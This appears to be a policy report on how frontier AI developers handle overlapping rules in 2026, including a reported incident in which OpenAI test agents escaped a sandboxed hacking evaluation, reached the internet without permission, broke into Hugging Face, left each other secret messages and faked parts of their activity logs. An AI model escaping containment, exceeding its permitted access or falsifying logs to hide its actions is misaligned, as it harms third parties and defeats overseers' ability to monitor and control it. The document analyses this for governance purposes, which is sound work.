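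Outsiders can check some of the results by comparing a company's privacy notices from before and after October. The assessments of safeguards will be harder to check, because outsiders have to rely on the ICO for them. The commitments also cover only personal data, so a company could honour all of them even if its models escaped from test environments, as long as the escape didn't expose anyone's data.

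The ICO has started looking at that kind of case too. It has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent testing of AI agents. Until 20 November, it also collected evidence on agents from developers and other experts, which it will use in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 to discuss whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that hosts policy discussions, organised further talks and published ten principles on 4 December. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential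 decisions. Under the principles, developers should also make their models "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to LaCasse.

An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken any of these pledges. A model that is "transparent by design" could have published weights, have a long system card, or tell users it is a machine. By contrast, the ICO's demand for transparency means that a company must tell people what it does with their data, and anyone can check whether it has.

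The principles were probably not meant for this kind of checking. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system and describes them as human values and limits for judging choices. They are closer to guiding principles such as the OECD's of 2019 than to the codes that governments have asked developers to sign.

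It is unclear what companies did to accept the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, while the foundation's announcement refers to participants who contributed to the principles and also names Amazon. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the talks, but these were confidential, so outsiders cannot compare drafts to see which ideas the companies resisted, as they could with the EU's code.

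## How one company meets several sets of rules at once

OpenAI took part in all four autumn pledges. It had already accepted the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, and it reports to the OECD on the G7's Hiroshima code. It also has to obey the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. OpenAI responds to most of these rules with a handful of documents, mainly its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and the system cards it publishes with new models.

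### OpenAI's documents side by side

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one set of rules to those of another. The one below names the OpenAI documents that address four common requirements. OpenAI's submissions to the EU's AI Office are not public, so the EU column lists what the code requires a signatory to send.

| Requirement | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | EU code | California's SB 53 |
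|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Report to the OECD | Preparedness Framework for the method, system cards for the results | Report on each model, sent to the AI Office | System cards, plus summaries of internal risks sent to the state |
| Safety framework | Report to the OECD | Preparedness Framework | Framework sent to the AI Office | Preparedness Framework |
| Model report | System cards | System cards | Report on each model, plus a documentation form | System cards |
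| Outside testing | Report to the OECD, system cards | System cards | Report on each model | System cards |

A single round of tests can help fill most of these cells. Suppose OpenAI hires outside biologists to find out whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The company can summarise the test in the system card for both the Seoul commitments and California's law, mention it in its next report to the OECD, and send the AI Office the full details.

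The consequences of skipping the test would vary much more. The EU code normally requires outside evaluators, while a developer in California only has to disclose how far outsiders took part, and could lawfully report that none did. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

The rules also cover different models and risks. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but reaches only half of the threshold in California's law. OpenAI would have to submit a full report on it to the AI Office but none to California.

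In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under its Preparedness Framework. Three months later, the EU published its code, which requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Unless OpenAI has since restored the category, the framework it gives the AI Office must cover harmful manipulation even though its public framework does not.

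A company that relies on a few documents can break several promises with one omission. In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the allegation as a possible breach of SB 53. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI also fell short of the promise it made in Seoul about publishing its models' risks.

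### Four strategies

A company can write one global document that satisfies the strictest rule and use it everywhere. Staff then have a single procedure to learn, and the company avoids telling two regulators different things. In 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its consumers worldwide. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the nearest equivalent among its safety documents. The disadvantage is that a promise OpenAI added to satisfy the AI Office would also become enforceable in California, even though California doesn't require it.

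Another option is a core document with regional additions. Google's privacy policy has one main text and extra sections for Europe and for American states. In frontier AI, Anthropic's 2025 report to the OECD came close to this approach, repeatedly referring readers to the company's Transparency Hub. This approach lets a company write and update each explanation in one place, but it makes more work for readers.

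Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. This makes the voluntary ones easier to revise, but a court might not accept the separation, and staff need to know which document to follow if the two conflict.

Finally, a company can withhold a product from a market. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It was mainly worried about data protection law, since the AI Act's duties for such models had not yet begun. Withholding a product saves the cost of compliance and puts some pressure on regulators, but the company loses sales to competitors that stay. It works only if the law applies because the company sells the product in that market. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, could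 hardly avoid it by turning away Californian customers.

Few large developers could follow just one of these strategies. Even a company with a single global framework has to send the AI Office details it would not want competitors or hackers to read.

### Costs and duplicated work

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with these rules. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants. That figure is of little use here because the Commission calculated it before lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models.

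The best evidence on duplication comes from the University of Tokyo's interviews about the OECD reports. Some companies had mostly rearranged information that was already published, which suggests that another report takes little work once a company has the facts. But the OECD's questionnaire carries no penalties, and lawyers would presumably take longer over a document that could lead to a fine.

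Suppose testing a model takes 100 working days and writing a report takes 10. A company that tests once and reports to four authorities needs 100 + 4 × 10 = 140 days. If the four authorities agreed on a single form, the company would need 110. If each authority required its own tests as well as its own report, the company would need 4 × 110 = 440. Authorities would therefore save companies much more time by accepting the same tests than by agreeing on a form.

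*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), suggests that companies send a short notice of an incident first and a full report once they have dealt with the emergency. It also proposes that authorities share what they receive, since most of the burden is in producing the information. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential material with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements, but some American state laws restrict sharing of the summaries that developers submit about their internal use of models.

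SB 53 has its own way to avoid duplicate reports. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and a developer could then follow those instead. But Congress has passed no such rules for frontier AI, so developers still have to report to each authority separately.

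### Does EU law shape conduct elsewhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on companies and laws beyond its borders. Companies want access to the European market, and if running two versions of a product is expensive, they apply the EU's rules everywhere.

A frontier model fits this description in some ways. Training one is expensive, so a developer would rather not train a separate model for Europe. If the EU code leads OpenAI to test a model for harmful manipulation before release, and OpenAI fixes a problem it finds, customers in Brazil also get the improved model. Paperwork is much easier to divide by region. OpenAI can send its reasoning to the EU and publish a short summary for everyone else. The EU is therefore more likely to change how companies test their models than what people outside Europe learn about the tests.

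The timing of xAI's overdue safety framework is some evidence that the EU code affects companies, but most developers' frameworks are older than the code. Outsiders lack the records needed to show which tests companies added because of European rules.

The EU's influence on American law looks weaker. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the one President Biden used in his 2023 executive order. The EU, California and New York all seem to have borrowed their approach to safety frameworks from the same few developers.

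### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with OpenAI's tests of how well several of its models could hack. About 700 AI agents running on the models joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
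- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage. It fixes some of the flaws and resumes testing.
- **11 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack, which it attributes to an AI agent.
- **19 July:** An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects this activity to the attack on Hugging Face.
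- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

The regimes differ on whether OpenAI had to report the incident and by when. Times in the last column run from 20 July, when OpenAI says it made the connection.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Date due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Incidents, without a definition | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | No defined incidents | None | None |
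| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Not fixed |
| EU code | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 25 July, as a cybersecurity breach |
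| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours | 23 July, had the law been in force |

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, also uses California's definition. Canada's code, the White House's 2023 and 2026 pledges, and the Paris Declaration set no deadline for companies to report incidents.

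All the fixed deadlines start when a company learns of the incident, so a company that is slow to notice an attack gets more time. Eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI. The exact starting point is also in dispute. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state claims in its complaint that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, citing OpenAI's own account. OpenAI said in its August report that its own monitoring had detected the attack and that it had notified Hugging Face.

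### What the rules required

The break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI could object that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on sale, or that the break-in caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. If the agents reached personal data about Europeans, the second objection would be weaker, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

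California's emergency office decided that the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). The decision is easy to understand for most of the law's categories, since nobody died or was injured, but it is less clear for the category covering deceptive models.

Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three tests. The model must have deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, the deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

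KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets the law's test.

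When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. At the end of August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue, but they appeared more than two weeks after Snow gave the state's view.

The third test remains the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident caused limited financial damage and fell far short of mass injury. OpenAI gave the other side some support by calling the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world" and evidence that agents could work around technical controls. But a warning about what such systems might do is weaker evidence than a finding that one nearly caused a catastrophe.

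The public would not have learned much from a state report anyway. Developers send these reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and Arnold and Llerena say the law requires little more than the date and a brief summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The state may have learned something from the summaries of internal risk that large developers must send it. The main model in the attack was an internal research model, so OpenAI's next summary might have covered it. But Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the duty as applying to assessments a company has made, so a company that has not assessed a risk has nothing to summarise.

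### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI disclosed more than SB 53 would have required, even if the incident had been reportable. The company announced its role one day after making the connection to Hugging Face. It added updates on 28 and 29 July (OpenAI, 2026), and a technical report followed on 26 August. It also reported the flaw to the maker of the software that its models had exploited. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account does not name them.

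It is unclear from public accounts whether the documents OpenAI had voluntarily given the AI Office by 25 July included a formal incident report. OpenAI did file such a report about the German wiki, so it was willing to use the procedure.

Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research looked at 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore provides good evidence about the agents' behaviour but little about OpenAI's.

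Arnold and Llerena worry that other developers will see a reason to stay silent, because a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't. OpenAI faced two lawsuits, though mainly because of the attack itself, which Hugging Face had announced first.

### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

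LASST cites a section of California's Civil Code to rule out the defence that the agents did the hacking on their own. The section, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

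The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. Stanciuc lists two claims, neither under SB 53. One is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the other is that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing.

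Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, repay its gains, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. That is far below the $1 million maximum under SB 53, but 400 violations would reach the same amount. The total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Each of those incidents might count, as might each misleading statement or affected person.

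The central dispute is whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. The complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Arnold and Llerena had written in July that it was hard to imagine OpenAI expecting its agents to escape. OpenAI's own timeline has since strengthened the state's argument. A team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July after an outage that agents had caused. But the agents used previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how agents had been communicating.

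OpenAI also complains that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer faces. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, and METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems or written instructions to control the models they test. But if the whole industry takes too little care, that is only a partial defence for OpenAI and a reason to sue other companies too.

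The claim about misleading statements matters most for companies that answer to several sets of rules at once. California can challenge a false statement about safety testing without SB 53, and under the older law it may not matter whether the company made the statement in a legal filing or a voluntary pledge. OpenAI describes its testing in its framework, its system cards and its reports to the OECD. A lawyer can compare these descriptions with one another and with the company's internal records.

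The state may have trouble getting those records. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoena with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a court can order OpenAI to hand over more, and outsiders may learn what METR and Redwood Research agreed not to investigate.

### Shared standards

Technical standards give companies a common way to organise this work. The two best known are the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published that December.

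NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions. A company governs by deciding who is responsible for risks, maps the risks of a particular system, measures them with tests, and manages them by choosing which to reduce first. NIST added a guide to generative AI in 2024. The framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a more formal standard. To follow it, a company adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and chooses controls from a list, giving reasons for any it leaves out. It then audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An outside body can certify that the company has such a system, and normally returns each year to check. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

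A company can use either standard as the common reference for a crosswalk, a table that matches requirements across sets of rules. The company links each rule in the EU code, SB 53 and the Hiroshima code to the same list of internal tasks, rather than comparing every pair of documents. With six sets of rules, that means six comparisons instead of fifteen. NIST publishes crosswalks between its framework and other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which saves companies some of the work.

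The standards also have some legal weight. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it takes national and international standards into account, and the Hiroshima code calls on developers to help write and use such standards. A Texas law in force since January 2026 goes further and gives companies a possible defence if they follow NIST's guide to generative AI. In the EU, a company is presumed to comply with the Act only if it follows harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not create this presumption.

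Neither standard sets a capability threshold or specifies how strong a test environment must be, so two companies could hold the same certificate while one accepts far more risk than the other. The certificate may also cover only part of a company's activities, and customers have to check whether it includes research as well as products.

An ISO auditor might still have helped OpenAI in the summer of 2026. One team saw agents exchanging messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what those messages meant. Auditors of management systems look for such failures by tracing a past warning through the company to see who received it and what they did. Only technical testers could have found out whether the closed environment could hold hundreds of agents.

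## How companies try to shape the rules that apply to them

A company that faces several sets of rules can also try to change them. AI developers have asked California to count following other governments' arrangements as compliance with its own law (equivalence), asked Congress to override state laws (preemption), and supported some bills.

### OpenAI's request for equivalence

On 11 August 2025, seven weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent him a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state law if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI already qualified on both counts, because it had said it would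 sign the EU code and had agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, on testing its models for dangers to national security.

Lehane's best argument was that federal testers have security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. But SB 53 doesn't require California to test models, and an agreement with CAISI to test for national security risks doesn't replace the public framework and incident reports that the law requires.

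The EU code is a closer match to SB 53. It requires more outside testing than SB 53 does but requires companies to publish much less. Under the letter's proposal, California would also have accepted a company's signature on the code as enough, which the EU does not. If a company signed the code and then neglected it, California would have had to wait for the EU to act.

A critic writing as nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI was looking for the most lenient regulator. The description is fair for the CAISI option but less so for the EU one.

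OpenAI also appealed on behalf of small firms. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote in the website version of its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*. The final law largely met this concern by placing most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

California did not grant the request. SB 53 lets federal rules substitute for the state's only on incident reporting, and only if they are about as strict. OpenAI nevertheless said it was "pleased" that the law had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Matsui (2025).

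### Preemption in Congress and by executive order

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. It would free every developer from the state rules, including those that had signed nothing. Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several ways to achieve it:

- **May 2025:** The House passes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. In July the Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove it.
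- **November 2025:** President Trump calls for "one Federal Standard", and Republicans look for another bill to carry preemption, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports. They try the annual defence bill but drop the idea in December.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, publish a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
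- **July 2026:** They introduce a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win the midterm elections, and Trahan proposes to let stricter state laws stand.

Developers disagreed about the first attempt. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the Trump administration that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ten-year ban in a *New York Times* article that June. He wanted a federal transparency standard first, which could then replace the state laws.

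The executive order told the attorney general to create a task force only to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), arguing that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. To get a state law struck down, the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

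In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the power to do this.

A lawsuit can help change a law even if no court rules on it. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before a judge had decided either case. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's politicians had already argued about the law and postponed it before anyone sued.

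### What the FRONTIER Act would exchange

The FRONTIER Act offers stronger federal duties in return for displacing state ones. Like California's law, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out several duties that go further:

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
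|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Largely up to the company | Must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Audit of compliance | None | Every year |
| Check on whether safeguards are adequate | None | Continuous, by a licensed outside body, for the very largest developers |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

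The largest developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The outside body would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a question of adequacy that a compliance audit leaves out.

In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. If the word "new" stays in the bill, a state could argue that the limit doesn't cover laws already in force, so Congress would do well to clarify the wording.

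Policy groups liked this version much better than the June draft. The Institute for Law & AI had considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but argued against passing it unless its preemption was narrowed. One of its researchers, Charlie Bullock, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His comment is one of ten statements of praise, none from an AI developer, in the Office of Representative Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. Some of the ten still wanted changes. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

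Trahan's proposal of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline, which it would lose under ordinary preemption. Companies would still have to follow both laws, so the proposal would protect the states' work but give developers much less of the uniformity they asked for. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective when one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more incidents.

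At the start of December 2026, no federal statute preempts the state laws on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan many more, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asks the next majority leader for a "day-one plan" that includes outside evaluation of models. But Trump can veto what they pass, and McQue expects stiff opposition from his administration in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026).

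### The argument about fifty state regimes

Companies argue that fifty different sets of state rules would raise their costs without making anyone safer. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warns that a "patchwork" of rules would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety work.

The earlier example can support his argument. If testing a model takes 100 working days and writing a report takes 10, a single national report would bring the total to 110 days, while fifty state reports would bring it to 600. Separate tests and reports for each state would bring it to 5,500. Regulators would learn nothing new about the model from most of the extra work.

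So far, though, only three states have passed such laws for frontier developers, and the laws are very similar. Some of the differences are safeguards that the later laws added. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois required independent audits, which OpenAI now counts among the essential elements of a national standard. If Congress had blocked state laws in May 2025, none of the three would have been available as a model for a national standard.

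The companies' argument is stronger when applied to future laws. A fourth or fifth state might define an incident differently or require a separate test for the same risk, and compliance costs would then grow faster than the benefits. OpenAI's answer in 2026 is what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's laws until they amount to a national standard. This position is friendlier to the states than the 2025 letter, but Lehane still wants them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

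### Backing a particular law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before it became law. The company said it would have preferred a federal law, but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington to agree on one. The bill's supporters could cite the endorsement against the claim that no developer could accept the bill. Supporting it required fairly little of Anthropic, because the company already published a safety framework.

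OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53. In August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect the models better throughout development. The Next Web notes that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover a model that deceives its own developer without accessing anyone else's data.

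OpenAI has also backed bills on other subjects. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI strongly supported safeguards for children who use companion chatbots and said the bill built on measures it had long supported. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* lists this bill among four the company supported. Two of the others cover independent safety assessments and AI auditors, and the third covers screening for biological threats.

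A company that asks for tougher rules may be trying to burden its competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, said the new rules could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had already begun paying for such safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its rivals pay for them too. Kimura added that the safeguards might also be necessary.

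The argument that regulation protects large AI companies from smaller competitors is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up below that line would avoid most of the cost unless California extended the new duties to it. Anthropic, Google and Meta could not avoid the cost, but they can afford it.

### Political spending

Companies and their executives have also spent heavily on elections. The figures below date from early 2026, before most of the midterm campaign, so final totals will be higher. Some figures are for money raised, others are for money set aside, and one is a single gift.

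| Group | Main backers | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025 | A single, light federal standard |
| Meta's political groups | Meta | About $65 million set aside for state races | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

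On these figures, the side that wants lighter rules had far more money, although Public First Action was seeking other donors. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as its first major target when he ran for Congress. It planned to spend millions of dollars against him, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Such a campaign can discourage other legislators from writing AI bills even if the targeted candidate wins.

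Brockman gave the money personally, and OpenAI isn't responsible for everything its president does with his own wealth. But in July 2026 OpenAI praised New York for showing that states could share an approach, after a group partly funded by Brockman had targeted the law's author. Lawmakers deciding how much weight to give a company's endorsement would reasonably consider both what the company says and what its president funds.

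### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. In Seoul, each company had set its own thresholds. Shared thresholds would prevent a company from choosing one that suited it, provided the companies could agree on how to measure capability.

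OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

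Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Developers would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

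Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in California's law, New York's law and the FRONTIER Act. If he counted fine-tuning, as California does, most of these models are not "frontier models" under California's law, and Anthropic would have no legal duty to publish a safety report on each. California's Department of Technology could address this problem in its recommendation on the definition, due by 1 January. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold, according to its official summary, which does not mention lowering it.

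Amodei has also argued in essays for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. This is a marked change from January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable. Anthropic's support for a slowdown still depends on other leading developers joining in a way that everyone can verify. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law, so agreed limits will probably remain a proposal for another voluntary code until a government approves them.

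### Do voluntary codes delay law?

Critics of voluntary codes suspect that companies sign them to delay legislation. If so, we would expect companies to cite their commitments when they oppose a bill, and lawmakers to give way. In some cases, though, a code or common industry practice became the basis for binding rules.

| Voluntary measure | How people used it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with federal testers | OpenAI offered it in March 2025 in return for relief from state laws | Congress passed no preemption |
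| EU code and CAISI agreements | OpenAI cited them in asking for an exemption from California's rules | Newsom signed SB 53 without it |
| White House accord of 2026 | A presidential adviser treated safety as settled | No federal law so far |
| White House commitments of 2023 | Biden's executive order built on them | Developers had to report test results until Trump revoked the order |
| Safety frameworks, including those promised in Seoul | State legislators made them compulsory | California, New York and Illinois passed laws |

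OpenAI's two requests show that a company will cite voluntary commitments to argue against binding rules, but not that the argument works, since OpenAI got neither the preemption nor the exemption it wanted. Canada's code outlasted the bill it was meant to precede, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued before an election.

The best evidence that voluntary commitments delay legislation is that Congress has still not regulated frontier AI, more than three years after companies made the first White House commitments. But Congress has failed for much longer to pass a general privacy law, even though there was no comparable code for privacy. It might have been just as slow to regulate AI without the commitments.

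Voluntary codes may weaken laws more than they delay them. CSIS found that state bills that followed industry practice passed, while stricter ones failed. Legislators can base a bill on a published framework, and companies can hardly call it unworkable, but the framework also gives them a reason to call anything stricter excessive.

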